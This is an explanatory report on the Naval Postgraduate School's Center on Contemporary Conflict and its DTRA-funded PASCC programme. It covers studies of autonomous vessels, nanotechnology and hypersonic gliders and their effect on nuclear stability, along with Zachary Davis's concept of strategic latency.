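# Research on Emerging Technology and Nuclear Stability at the Naval Postgraduate School: the Center on Contemporary Conflict, PASCC and Zachary Davis

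## What the centre and PASCC were, and how they chose research

The Center on Contemporary Conflict was the research wing of the Department of National Security Affairs at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS), the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California. From 2011 it hosted the Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (PASCC), which paid for studies of nuclear, chemical and biological threats and for unofficial talks about them with experts from other countries. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, funded the project. Zachary Davis, a research professor at NPS and senior fellow at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, worked on overlapping questions, but Livermore published his books and his paper on artificial intelligence (AI).

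Much of this work is about whether a new technology could upset the balance between nuclear powers, and it relies on a few ideas from deterrence theory.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each have 100 nuclear missiles. A is considering a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy B's nuclear forces before B can use them. A's planners expect to destroy 90 missiles. The remaining ten could still destroy ten of A's cities, so B has a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. If A's leaders believe B would retaliate, they expect to lose more than they could gain and hold back, which is called deterrence. When B is deterred in the same way, neither side has a rational reason to strike first, and the two have strategic stability.

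New technology can disturb this arrangement even if neither side adds warheads. If A learns to track B's mobile launchers and submarines, A's planners may expect to destroy 99 missiles instead of 90, and a missile defence might stop the last one. If B's leaders fear that A has reached this point, they may build more missiles or prepare to launch at the first warning of an attack, which makes a false alarm far more dangerous. A capability that does not work can have the same effect if the other side thinks it works.

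Governments define stability differently. James Smith of the US Air Force Academy led a PASCC project to compare the nuclear powers' definitions. According to the project's description in the Naval Postgraduate School's *2015 PASCC Annual Report* (2015), stability during the Cold War was largely a calculation of the balance between weapons, while later the emphasis was on avoiding tension and building predictable relations.

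### How the programme came to Monterey

DTRA had earlier run such studies through its Office for Advanced Systems and Concepts, which closed in June 2011. PASCC took over its functions. Anne Clunan, who directed the centre, said the core task of both was to anticipate how the United States and its allies could reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction. She said in a Naval Postgraduate School article that most of the studies up to then had dealt with nuclear weapons, proliferation, biosecurity and terrorism.

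The transfer built on a relationship with DTRA that Peter Lavoy, a former member of the NPS faculty, had started and that he and other faculty members had developed over 12 years. By 2011 Lavoy had become a senior Pentagon official for Asian and Pacific affairs. NPS scholars had also written for the old office, which issued a workshop report on terrorist innovation by Maria Rasmussen and Mohammed Hafez in August 2010. Clunan (2013), in *Center on Contemporary Conflict, Department of National Security Affairs (Brochure)*, counted 40 scholars affiliated with the centre and also listed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the National Intelligence Council and two regional military commands among its sponsors. PASCC was the largest programme the centre managed for others.

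Sources differ on when PASCC began. The school's article dates the launch to June 2011, while its later calls for proposals give May. The 2015 annual report says DTRA has sponsored PASCC "since 2012". This most likely refers to the US fiscal year 2012, which began in October 2011. The same report counts fiscal year 2015 as the fourth year of operations, and the Naval Postgraduate School's *PASCC 2014 Annual Report* (2014) counts fiscal year 2014 as the third.

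### From public call to published report

Each round began with a public solicitation (a "broad agency announcement" in American procurement) posted on the government website Grants.gov. A Senior Steering Group helped the director set priorities. In 2015 its members came from private foundations, the national laboratories, the State Department and other defence bodies.

The Naval Postgraduate School's solicitation for fiscal year 2014, *Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering WMD*, excluded training, the development of new technologies, conventional terrorism and projects mainly about cyber security. PASCC was to study how technologies might affect security and leave building them to other agencies.

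Applicants first sent a white paper, an outline of eight to 15 pages with a rough budget, so that they did not have to write a full proposal that had little chance. Government reviewers then decided whether the idea was of particular value to the programme, and they could suggest a smaller or differently focused project. They invited the applicants they favoured to submit a full proposal, with a technical part and a detailed budget, but the invitation did not guarantee funding. In the 2016 round, reviewers judged applications on quality and rigour, fit with the solicitation, the applicant's qualifications and whether the cost was realistic.

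A Navy contracting office in San Diego signed the awards, which typically ran for 12 months. The school expected most to cost between $50,000 and $250,000. National laboratories and other federally funded research centres could not enter the open competition, but they could submit ideas for separate evaluation.

The fiscal year 2013 solicitation from the Naval Postgraduate School's Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering WMD (PASCC) required researchers to deliver a final report within 30 days of finishing their project and to help spread the results. The school put most reports in the Homeland Security Digital Library, which it manages. Of the 12 reports it released in 2015, nine were public, two were for official use only, and one had both a public and a restricted version. The public collection therefore contains a large part of PASCC's output, but not all of it.

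### The 2015 round

The solicitation for fiscal year 2015 came out in the spring of 2014, and 55 organisations answered with more than 100 white papers. A Proposal Review Committee met in August. DTRA's money reached the school in November, the first grants followed in December, and the last went out by the end of June 2015. PASCC made 27 awards, nine for dialogues and 18 for studies, to 20 organisations.

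A dialogue here is an unofficial meeting between countries, attended either by non-officials alone (Track 2) or by non-officials and some officials (Track 1.5). PASCC normally reserved half of its funding for these meetings. The annual report does not identify which nine awards were dialogues, but the nine projects that most clearly consist of them cost about $2.1 million, very close to half of the total.

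The solicitation had asked for work on five themes:

1. the spread of weapons of mass destruction and weapons of mass effect, including new threats from states and other groups;
2. the means of delivering them, from missiles and submarines to unconventional methods;
3. treaties, international organisations and other mechanisms for controlling them;
4. less-studied regions, meaning those other than Europe, Russia and China;
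5. threats to strategic stability that arise in other domains, such as space, cyberspace and the sea.

PASCC used "weapons of mass destruction" only for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It used "weapons of mass effect" for any other weapons whose casualties or disruption might have strategic effects. Because the second definition depends on a weapon's consequences rather than how it works, it could cover weapons that did not yet exist. Clunan had predicted in 2011 that the meaning of both terms would change with technology.

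Within the first theme, the school put special emphasis on "strategic weapons of the future", and gave infectious diseases, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and autonomous systems as examples. None of the 27 project descriptions has autonomy or AI as its subject. The closest is a project on nuclear proliferation at the University of California at San Diego, whose researchers planned to use a statistical model and 65 years of data to forecast which states would seek nuclear weapons.

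Two of the 27 projects centred on new technology. The National Academy of Sciences received $159,000 to assess what advances in the life sciences meant for the Biological Weapons Convention, ahead of a 2016 review conference in Geneva. The National Bureau of Asian Research, a think tank, received $225,000 for four Track 1.5 dialogues on space, cyberspace and stability in the Asia-Pacific. Together, the two awards came to $384,000, about 9 percent of the $4,167,000 listed for all the projects. The school's accounts give a slightly higher total for research support, about $4.29 million, probably because the project descriptions follow the original proposals.

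The share doubles to about 18 percent if one includes two further awards to the UPMC Center for Health Security that touch on new biology. One was for work on international safety norms for research on dangerous pathogens, and the other was for a biosecurity dialogue with Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia. Most of the money still went to more familiar questions, such as Saudi Arabia's nuclear intentions, Indian battlefield nuclear weapons and the lessons of South Africa's disarmament. One series of talks with China cost $400,000, more than the two technology projects together.

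It is hard to tell why a stated interest in autonomous systems produced no award, because the school published its choices but not the white papers it turned down. Few researchers may have proposed work on autonomy, or the committee may have preferred other proposals. PASCC depended on the proposals it received, and naming a topic in a solicitation did not reserve money for it.

One year of awards is also limited evidence about the programme. The reports that the school released in 2015 included one on military nanotechnology, by Margaret Kosal of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and one on hyper-glide delivery systems, which carry a warhead to its target in a very fast glide. Neither appears among that year's awards, so both were presumably funded earlier. The solicitation for fiscal year 2013 listed synthetic biology, neuroscience, nanotechnology and directed energy (weapons such as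 lasers) as examples of emerging technologies, but not AI or autonomy. The 2015 figures cover only one round, so they don't show whether PASCC funded a study of AI in another.

The size of the competition and the budget varied too. The first round, for fiscal year 2012, drew nearly 230 research ideas and led to 28 awards. For fiscal year 2013, the centre reported more than 100 submissions on its website, *Center on Contemporary Conflict*, and forecast over 15 projects worth about $3 million; NPS later counted more than 20 awards. For fiscal year 2016, there were 67 white papers, and reviewers recommended 25 projects. NPS's own share of the work also fell over time. Clunan had expected a third of the first projects to be at the school, but in fiscal year 2015 its faculty received 8 percent of the research money.

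### After Monterey

NPS lost the programme soon after this. According to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2016), NPS managed PASCC through early fiscal year 2016, which began in October 2015. The Academy's Institute for National Security Studies then took over, with James Smith as its director and an estimated $3.5 million to $4 million a year for awards. The trade news site CBRNE Central, in its notice of the Academy's first call, gave fiscal year 2017 as the start. Both dates may be right, because NPS had already picked projects for 2016 and the first round the Academy could choose would have been 2017. The Naval Postgraduate School's *PASCC Quarterly Newsletter / December 2016* (2016) came out after both dates, so the school's involvement did not end immediately with the handover.

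The Academy gave new technology more prominence, making "future technologies of mass effect" a theme of its own. Autonomous systems were again among the examples, along with synthetic biology and additive manufacturing (3D printing). The Academy also wanted research on "non-obvious linkages between civilian technologies and possible warfare". An amended solicitation, the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction*, replaced the five themes with seven. Emerging threats remained a theme, and the new themes included the rapid delivery of military capabilities and defence against improvised threats, both closer to the immediate needs of the armed forces.

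PASCC was still active in January 2019, when white papers were due for a call that DTRA had requested. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Project on Advanced Systems and Concepts for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* offered $30,000 in total for a workshop and report on how adversaries might combine cyberattacks with weapons of mass destruction or substitute cyberattacks for them. This came close to the cyber security work that PASCC had always excluded, and it shows how broadly the idea of mass effect could be interpreted. The call listed blinding weapons, directed energy and offensive cyber operations among the emerging threats.

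The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Strategic Trends Division Broad Agency Announcement (BAA)* (2020) shows that by October 2020 DTRA was soliciting similar research directly, through its Strategic Trends Research Initiative. The initiative funds the same mix of studies and unofficial dialogues, with a focus on threats five to ten years ahead. The agency's *FY25-29 Strategic Trends Research Initiative Broad Agency Announcement* (2024) set aside $35.88 million over five years, about $7.2 million a year, and described the initiative as the only Defense Department programme sponsoring such dialogues on weapons of mass destruction. If that is accurate, PASCC had stopped sponsoring them by August 2024. The two programmes are very similar, but that does not prove that one formally succeeded the other.

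The Defense Threat Reduction Agency stopped taking new submissions on 4 September 2025. Its *FY25-29 Strategic Trends Research Initiative Broad Agency Announcement* cites an order to suspend certain operations until the Pentagon issued guidance on its dealings with think tanks, and gives no date for reopening.

It is unclear from these documents whether the centre in Monterey still operates. In 2016 the Academy still described it in the present tense as the research wing of its department, but wrote that it had "previously hosted" seminars, dialogues and exercises.

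## What the funded studies found about new technologies

In its early rounds, PASCC funded studies of autonomous vessels, nanotechnology and hypersonic gliders, three technologies that might affect the nuclear balance. The work on vessels bears most directly on stability, because it concerns the submarines a country would rely on to retaliate.

### Submarines and the vessels that might follow them

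A submarine carrying ballistic missiles is hard to destroy because an attacker has to find it first. American planners took this protection for granted. In *Submarine and Autonomous Vessel Proliferation*, James Clay Moltz (2012), an NPS professor who was directing PASCC by 2015, asked whether it would last. His project was a scoping study, a short survey of published material that identifies a problem and proposes further research. It cost $46,596, a little below the range the school expected for most awards.

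He wrote that submariners discussed the danger in private, but that the subject was almost taboo in the Navy's publications. He also cited a Congressional Research Service report of October 2012, which raised the possibility of a fleet of fewer than 12 missile submarines at a single home port but did not address whether an enemy could hunt them there.

Moltz argued that stability at sea during the Cold War had depended on long-range missiles, submarines that were hard to find, and no exports. He thought people remembered all three conditions as more secure than they had been.

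Long range mattered because it let submarines stay far from the enemy's coast, and both superpowers needed nearly two decades to achieve it. The early American Regulus submarines had to surface to fire. The first Polaris missiles of the 1960s could fly 1,200 miles, but their likely targets lay at least 750 miles inland, so a submarine had to come within about 450 miles of the coast, where it was easier to find and its commander had a reason to fire early in a crisis. The Soviet Union gained truly long-range missiles in the mid-1970s and the United States in the late 1970s.

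Missile submarines depended on quiet engines and on numbers to stay hidden. By Moltz's count, the United States had 36 at the height of the Cold War, operating from about six locations, which made tracking them all extremely difficult. Soviet submarines were noisier, so their commanders could not be confident of surviving in the open ocean. The Soviet navy eventually planned to keep the submarines close to home in a crisis.

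Neither superpower exported its most advanced submarines or its methods of hunting submarines. The United States made an exception for Britain, and the Soviet Union leased one nuclear-powered attack submarine to India from 1988 to 1991, with Soviet engineers running the reactor. This restraint was largely voluntary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows countries to trade in nuclear submarines and their fuel, and international inspections of the fuel end once it enters a military propulsion programme.

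By 2012, Moltz saw the conditions on range and exports failing among the newer nuclear powers. France had given Pakistan submarines and the technology to build more, and Russia had supplied India with submarine-launched cruise missiles with a range of only 300 kilometres. Diesel submarines have to come close to the surface to communicate and recharge their batteries, and those with short-range missiles have to do so near an opponent's shore. He feared this would bring back the early Cold War incentive to fire first.

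Autonomous vessels threatened the concealment of submarines, including American ones. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the Pentagon, was working on an unmanned surface ship called ACTUV. Once another sensor had directed it towards a submarine, ACTUV would follow using active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, and so works even against very quiet submarines. The designers wanted ACTUV to travel thousands of kilometres over several months with little human supervision, and Moltz noted that a navy could also arm it.

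Some American naval experts had proposed large underwater drones that would wait in a narrow passage until signaled, then release mines or short-range torpedoes. Moltz considered the technology simple enough for other countries to deploy within 20 to 30 years. An enemy could launch these drones from a trawler or a leased merchant ship outside an American base.

The danger was greatest for a small fleet with few ports. The United States had only two bases for its missile submarines. Replacement submarines would probably cost well over $6 billion each, and some experts thought the fleet could shrink to eight. Moltz warned that at times only one submarine might be at sea in each ocean.

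### Why the number of ports matters

To illustrate with numbers that do not come from Moltz, suppose an enemy has a 50 percent chance of trailing each submarine, independently of the others. The chance of trailing both submarines in a fleet of two is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. For all the submarines in a fleet of ten, it is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 percent, so at least one would almost certainly escape and be able to retaliate.

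Now suppose all ten submarines leave from one port and the enemy stations trackers outside it. The trackers have a 50 percent chance of succeeding, and if they do, they pick up every submarine. Each submarine still has a 50 percent chance of being trailed, but the chance that the enemy trails all ten rises from 0.1 percent to 50 percent. If the fleet uses two ports, with separate trackers outside each, that chance is 25 percent, and with ten ports it is 0.1 percent again.

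In this extreme case, extra submarines add no safety unless they use other ports. In practice, they would add some safety even from the same port, because submarines leave on different days and their navy can search the exit between departures.

Several of Moltz's remedies follow this logic. He suggested rotating crews at up to a dozen American or allied bases, varying patrols, and building smaller, cheaper submarines so the Navy could afford more. He also wanted tighter export controls on unmanned vessels, torpedoes and equipment for hunting submarines, and an agreement among suppliers to stop selling nuclear submarines.

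Another of Moltz's proposals could reduce stability. He suggested a small fleet of advanced diesel submarines, perhaps a dozen against China, that could operate near foreign ports and threaten both attack and missile submarines. This might help the United States in a war, but it would expose Chinese missile submarines to the danger he wanted to remove for American ones. China might then build more missiles or prepare to launch them sooner.

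### How the forecast looks now

Counted from 2012, the forecast covers 2032 to 2042, so it is too early to judge it. In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, reached a much more reassuring conclusion for roughly the same period. He expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that new sensors and drones will help a navy protect its submarines near home sooner than they will help a distant enemy find them.

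His calculations show how hard it is to search the sea. In one example, ten American attack submarines look for five missile submarines in about 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes for either Russian or Chinese patrols. Each attack submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour and detects anything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. Together, the ten need 63 days to cover the whole area.

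That is enough only if the missile submarines stay still. If they move, one may slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding each one. These figures favour the hunters because Stefanick assumed that they know which region each submarine patrols, never get a false alarm and meet no resistance.

Underwater drones would have trouble following a submarine even after finding it. To stay hidden, they would have to use passive sonar, which only listens and gives a sound's direction but not a reliable distance. A drone would have to manoeuvre repeatedly to work out the submarine's position, while moving at least as fast as the submarine and running for as long. According to a Chinese study cited by Stefanick, a large American drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour,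 but only 560 kilometres at twice that speed.

Drones could work in relays, each calling another before its power ran out. Stefanick assumed that they could signal over 10 kilometres, which is generous because a sound loud enough to carry that far would probably reveal them. Each drone would then cover 100 square kilometres, so covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. The total depends heavily on the signalling distance, and the 100,000 would fall to 1,000 if drones could signal over 100 kilometres.

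This is strong evidence against secret trailing across the open ocean, but it does not settle the question of ACTUV. Because a surface vessel does not try to hide, it can carry far more fuel, communicate by radio and use active sonar. Stefanick accepts these advantages, but surface drones are also easier to find and attack. A submarine can usually hear active sonar well before the sonar detects it, which gives it a chance to turn away. An enemy's surface trackers would be unlikely to survive long off an American port in wartime, but they would be harder to remove in peacetime, since sinking one in international waters could start a crisis.

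The two authors agree most about the danger near ports. Stefanick accepts that a hunter waiting outside a port doesn't have to search for submarines and can be much more confident of success. He also sees no simple way to stop drones from laying mines near submarine routes. But he argues that the defender has the advantage there, with ships, aircraft and seabed sensors close at hand. The United States already escorts its missile submarines between port and the place where they dive.

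The problem is more serious for Russia and China, whose submarine ports lie close to American allies. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Navy once knew exactly where Soviet missile submarines were and trailed those at sea with attack submarines. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage, because Russian and Chinese submarines have become quieter.

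On present evidence, Moltz was right to worry about a small fleet with only one or two routes out to sea, but drones look unlikely to make the oceans as a whole unsafe for missile submarines by the early 2040s. A cheap, quiet way for drones to communicate over long distances would weaken that judgement more than longer range would.

### Nanotechnology and hypersonic gliders

Nanotechnology posed a different problem because nobody knew which weapons it would produce. Jeremiah had said in 1995 that military uses of molecular manufacturing could change the balance of power more radically than nuclear weapons. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, Margaret Kosal (2014) wrote that such weapons had not yet appeared. She wanted a method for judging how any new technology might affect international security, and she tested it on Russia. PASCC released the report in April 2015.

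Kosal used scholarly and commercial publications, government documents, interviews and visits to scientific conferences. The research she encountered there had a wide range of possible uses. One group was working on coated silica particles to stop severe bleeding, and others were building tiny generators that draw power from movement. She thought swarms of small machines would need such advances in energy supply.

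She began with 12 variables and reduced them to eight:

1. whether the technology favours attack or defence;
2. whether it would transform warfare or only improve existing methods;
3. how well established the programmes are;
4. whether the money is private or public;
5. the strength of universities and research institutes;
6. how secret the work is;
7. whether scientific possibility or military demand drives it;
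8. how strictly governments regulate it.

Kosal borrowed a measure of the balance between attack and defence from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. It is the attacker's cost divided by the defender's. If an attacker must spend $2 billion to overcome a defence that costs $1 billion, the ratio is 2 and defence has the advantage. A ratio below 1 favours attack. The ratio is hard to estimate for a material that might end up in armour, medicine or a weapon. Kosal warned that rivals who can't tell the purpose of a programme have an incentive to assume the worst and respond in kind.

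In 2007 Vladimir Putin announced a $7 billion nanotechnology project, but Kosal could not establish how much of the money was for military research. She judged that Russian nanotechnology did not threaten other countries at the time, because financial mismanagement and changing views on infrastructure kept Russia from turning research into products. She added that the country's military programmes could still lead its neighbours and the United States to arm in response.

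The method remained unproven. Kosal planned to score each variable from 0 to 10 and add up the scores, but she was still testing the variables when she submitted the report. Adding up the scores can hide what matters most. A secret, offensive government programme could score 10 for secrecy and 10 for attack, but 0 for private funding and 0 for regulation, while an open, defensive, private programme under strict regulation would have the opposite scores and the same total of 20. One country is also too small a sample to show whether the variables separate dangerous programmes from harmless ones. Kosal intended to compare the country with others, and she contributed to a companion study, *Nanotechnology in a Globalized World* (2014), by Clunan, Rodine-Hardy and colleagues.

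Hypersonic gliders were much closer to deployment. A rocket carries the glider to a great height and releases it, and the glider then manoeuvres through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. PASCC funded the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Hyper-glide Delivery Systems and the Implications for Strategic Stability and Arms Reductions* (spring 2015). According to the abstract, the United States, Russia and China were all developing gliders, which could deliver conventional weapons quickly over long distances or evade missile defences. The abstract states no conclusion about stability, so it alone is not evidence for either side.

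Later analysis suggests that gliders do not make a disarming first strike much easier. According to Deep Cuts' *Escalation risks of Hypersonic Glide Vehicles* (2024), a brief on arms control in the Euro-Atlantic region, gliders arrive no sooner than existing ballistic missiles on a low trajectory. Their ability to get past missile defences may even strengthen deterrence, because a country with only a few missiles left after an attack can be more confident of retaliating with them. Deep Cuts still proposed measures to reduce the risk of escalation, because a weapon that leaves nuclear forces safe can make a conventional war harder to control.

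### Talks and crisis simulations

PASCC's unofficial talks could reveal how officials and experts in another country might interpret the arrival of a drone, for example. In a crisis, that matters as much as the drone's range, which a technical study can estimate.

PASCC's *2015 Annual Report* (2015) describes plans for four National Bureau of Asian Research meetings on space and cyberspace, led by Roy Kamphausen. Participants were to discuss how reliance on satellites and computer networks affected deterrence in the Asia-Pacific, and each meeting would lead to a report with recommendations. Such reliance could lead to escalation. If one country disables a satellite to hinder another's conventional forces, and the second country also uses that satellite to detect missile launches, it may fear that a nuclear attack is next. The description was written before the meetings, so it does not show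 whether the participants considered this danger likely.

Feroz Khan and colleagues at NPS ran a simulation in which people made decisions in an invented South Asian crisis. The school released the report, *South Asia Stability Workshop 2.0: A Crisis Simulation Report*, in September 2015. PASCC's listing of the report does not summarise how the players behaved, including how far they escalated or why.

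Even a full account of one game could not give the probability of nuclear war. Suppose players in a scenario would use nuclear weapons in 19 games out of 20. A single game could still end peacefully, so one peaceful result would not rule out a very dangerous scenario. Even after ten peaceful games in a row, the chance of nuclear use could be about one in four per game, because a run like that would still occur about one time in 20. These figures would apply only to that scenario and those players, who know that nobody will die. A game is better evidence that a particular path to war is possible, especially if the players did not expect to take it.

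Expert opinion has a similar limit. Organisers choose the participants, who often read the same work and influence one another, so agreement among 20 of them is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent experts. Some may also be defending their government's position. Repeated talks are more informative because researchers can compare what people say from year to year. The Chinese series had reached its eighth phase by March 2015, and the organisers of the Indian talks planned to compare each meeting with earlier ones.

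Outsiders can check only part of this record. In 2015 the school restricted two reports to official use, its own on the Indian talks and a study by the research institute RAND Corporation of who supplies the devices that help cruise missiles get past defences. A third report, on the South Asia simulation, had both a public and a restricted version. The public evidence is therefore most incomplete on South Asia, where the organisers of the Indian talks considered the risk of nuclear war among the highest in the world.

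### A common set of questions

These projects are hard to compare because the researchers asked different questions. Moltz examined whether a force would survive, while Kosal examined whether a state could develop a technology. In a 2023 NPS report, after PASCC had left the school, Huntley and Russell were more systematic. They paired each of four categories of technology with each of seven strategic vantage points, which gave 28 hypotheses. This makes it easier to see where two technologies might have opposite effects, or where nobody has yet done the research. Each hypothesis still needs its own evidence, which for many new technologies would mean detailed calculations like Stefanick's for submarines.

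## Zachary Davis's idea of strategic latency

Zachary Davis was interested in weapons that governments could have built but didn't, while PASCC's researchers usually began with a technology that someone was already building. Davis has a doctorate in international relations and worked for the Congressional Research Service, the State Department and the National Security Council before advising the National Counterproliferation Center, an intelligence office, in 2006 and 2007. By 2011 he was working at both NPS and Livermore, where he was part of the Center for Global Security Research.

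In *Strategic Latency and World Order*, Davis (2011) used "strategic latency" for a condition in which technologies that could give a military or economic advantage remain unused. He asked why so much capability stays unused and what signs would show that someone was about to turn it into a weapon. He wrote much more about the first question.

### Capability without weapons

Davis began by rejecting the idea that people eventually adopt every useful technology. Usefulness alone does not explain why armed forces quickly adopted radar, rockets and computers, while for hundreds of years nobody built the tank, parachute and submarine that Leonardo da Vinci designed.

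His main evidence came from weapons of mass destruction. Nine countries had nuclear arsenals when he wrote, while scores more operated nuclear power reactors, which give a government a head start towards a bomb. Sweden, Taiwan, Argentina and Brazil came close to building one but stopped. Chemical and biological weapons draw on ordinary civilian industries, so even more countries could make them, but experts knew of only a handful that had turned biological agents into weapons. Many countries that held back faced serious threats.

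In Davis's view, a capability stays dormant until political forces give a government the intention to use it. He concluded that access to technology had not been the main limit. He listed cost, doubtful military value, international norms, domestic politics and pressure from other countries as possible reasons for holding back, but did not rank them.

Some governments may deliberately keep a capability dormant, which Davis called hedging. They put the necessary technology in place but do not use it for military purposes, so they keep the option of a weapon without alarming their neighbours. Japan has an excellent record on nonproliferation, but its plutonium, advanced nuclear industry and civilian rocket programme put it "a few screwdriver turns" from a bomb. Davis thought Japan's choice might depend on its continued confidence that the United States would defend it with nuclear weapons.

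Davis also argues that while the atomic bomb came out of a secret government project, newer technologies more often come from private companies, and governments struggle to keep up with them. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan used offshore factories and global supply chains to sell nuclear weapons kits to Libya, North Korea and Iran.

Davis expected small-batch manufacturing to spread such capabilities further. Drug companies had begun using small production units to make exact quantities of a chemical when they needed it, which saved them from storing large, dangerous stocks. A small group might use similar equipment to make a chemical weapon without a large factory, and inspectors would find the production harder to detect.

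These changes weaken export controls, the rules under which governments restrict sales of goods with both civilian and military uses. Davis thought that the controls had worked despite their faults, partly because governments could learn about a buyer's intentions from whether the buyer accepted the conditions of a sale or tried to evade them. If buyers can get the technology without asking a government, governments lose this information as well as the control. Davis wrote that understanding intentions would then be the "last remaining hope" of dissuading or deterring those who might build the weapons.

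### What Davis wanted governments to do

Davis wanted countries with a new capability to refrain from turning it into a weapon, because an unused capability usually threatens others less than a finished weapon. He also wanted them to be open about their work. After the Cold War, the United States helped former Soviet states dispose of unwanted weapons, and this led to joint civilian research. Davis thought similar research on new technologies could help each side confirm that the other was not arming.

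Norms could help even without a treaty. If most governments regard a weapon as illegitimate, a leader who wants it has to decide openly to defy them. Davis accepted that norms do not stop anyone from making a weapon and are difficult to enforce.

Davis was less hopeful about new international agreements. His model was the nuclear bargain, in which countries receive civilian technology in return for giving up weapons. By 2011, he wrote, rising powers such as India, Brazil, China and Iran were challenging rules they thought favoured the countries that wrote them. A new bargain would have to offer them immediate and lasting benefits, and a highly motivated government might still break it.

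Davis thought that insecurity would turn latent technology into weapons faster than anything else. A country that fears aggression will look for whatever could protect it. His goal was therefore to keep strategic latency "as latent as possible for as long as possible".

Hedging complicates this advice, because a latent capability can already influence other countries. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents* raises the possibility that Japan's capability helps deter China, so more latency might sometimes be good. In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argued that a government can demand concessions in return for not building a bomb, but that being very close to one does not necessarily help. If the government has too little capability, its threat is not credible, and if it has too much, others doubt its promise to stop. Davis's definition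 does not fit these cases well, since a government that uses a capability to deter or bargain is already getting some advantage from it.

### Why weapons go unbuilt

The absence of a weapon is weak evidence that states are showing restraint. Davis's example was incapacitating chemicals, which might leave an army or a population delusional and defenceless. The Soviet Union and the United States both tried to make weapons from mind-altering drugs and gave up. In 2002, Russian special forces used fentanyl, a powerful opioid, against Chechen hostage-takers in a Moscow theatre, and Davis took this as a sign of continuing interest.

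The Moscow case also suggests a technical reason why armies have not adopted these drugs. The gas killed more than 100 hostages, because a dose that makes one person unconscious may kill another and nobody can control how much each person in a crowd inhales. Two superpowers would probably have abandoned such a weapon even if they had felt no restraint. Davis also wrote that the Chemical Weapons Convention does not ban incapacitating agents, but the treaty covers chemicals that cause temporary incapacitation and prohibits their use in war, though it makes an exception for law enforcement. The law may therefore also help explain why armies have not adopted these drugs.

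His nuclear examples are stronger. South Africa built nuclear weapons and then gave them up, so technical difficulty cannot explain its decision. Davis grouped it with Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but those countries inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, so their decisions are weaker evidence of why a government would choose not to build its own.

The argument also lacks a comparison with countries that wanted weapons and could not make them. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 countries could build a nuclear weapon and nine have done so. Access is then not enough to produce a bomb. But if another 20 countries wanted one and could not get enriched uranium, lack of access stopped them, and a study of only the first 50 would miss this. Two of Khan's three customers, Libya and Iran, had no bomb when Davis wrote. He also described terrorists as having the intent to use weapons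 of mass destruction but not the capability. His claim about access therefore fits industrial countries much better than it fits poorer countries or small groups.

Davis could reply that he had included cost and doubtful military value among the reasons for holding back. He also admitted that scholars did not understand restraint well enough to draw conclusions about new technologies. This is a fair defence of his claim that access was not the main limit, but it weakens the case for his remedies. Norms and reassurance matter less if a weapon is not worth having, and a technical advance could make it worth having without any change in intentions.

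Davis gave no measure of how close a technology is to military use, so it is difficult to say what would have proved him wrong. He wrote that cyber, space, lasers and geo-engineering (large-scale changes to the environment) had "crossed the tipping point", but he had earlier given space warfare and geo-engineering as examples of technologies that armed forces had been slow to adopt.

Scholars have the same trouble with nuclear technology, even though they have far more experience with it. Participants in a discussion reported by the Wilson Center argued that nuclear latency was a special case of strategic latency. They recognised that it was hard to measure and disagreed about whether it needed a precise definition.

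Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory took up the problem in *Strategic Latency* (2018), a later book on the concept edited by Davis and Nacht. Analysts often estimate how quickly a country could produce enough nuclear material for a bomb. Pilat thought this measure was too simple, because a country must also design the weapon, find a way to deliver it and perhaps test it, and it may get help from abroad. Iran had mastered uranium enrichment before it accepted limits on its programme in 2015, and he argued that even removing all its facilities would not end its latency, because the knowledge would remain. If no single measure works for nuclear weapons, one is even less likely to work for nanotechnology or synthetic biology.

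### How the idea changed

The first book on the subject, *Strategic Latency and World Power*, came out in 2014. Davis edited it with Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Livermore centre, and Michael Nacht, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's announcement, *Laboratory publishes national security book*, describes a 139-page book focused on additive manufacturing, lasers and robotics. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that hosted the launch, described the book as the work of Livermore and Los Alamos in partnership with the National Intelligence Council, which prepares long-range assessments for the US government. Library records for this book and the 2018 volume, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Latency and World Politics* and *Strategic Latency Red, White, and Blue*, list the US Department of Energy as the sponsor.

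The 2014 book redefined strategic latency as the inherent potential of technologies to cause significant shifts in the military or economic balance of power. Under the 2011 definition, a technology stopped being latent once someone exploited it, but under the new one, a technology in everyday use could still have latent potential. Commercial drones, for example, were already common when terrorists began to adapt them for attacks.

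By 2018 the concept had become very broad. Davis and Nacht wrote that most technologies can do both good and harm, and called this potential strategic latency. A term that covers most technologies does not help an intelligence agency decide which ones to watch. The editors organised the book around three colours: red for threats from adversaries, white for the wider history and study of technology, and blue for American efforts to acquire it.

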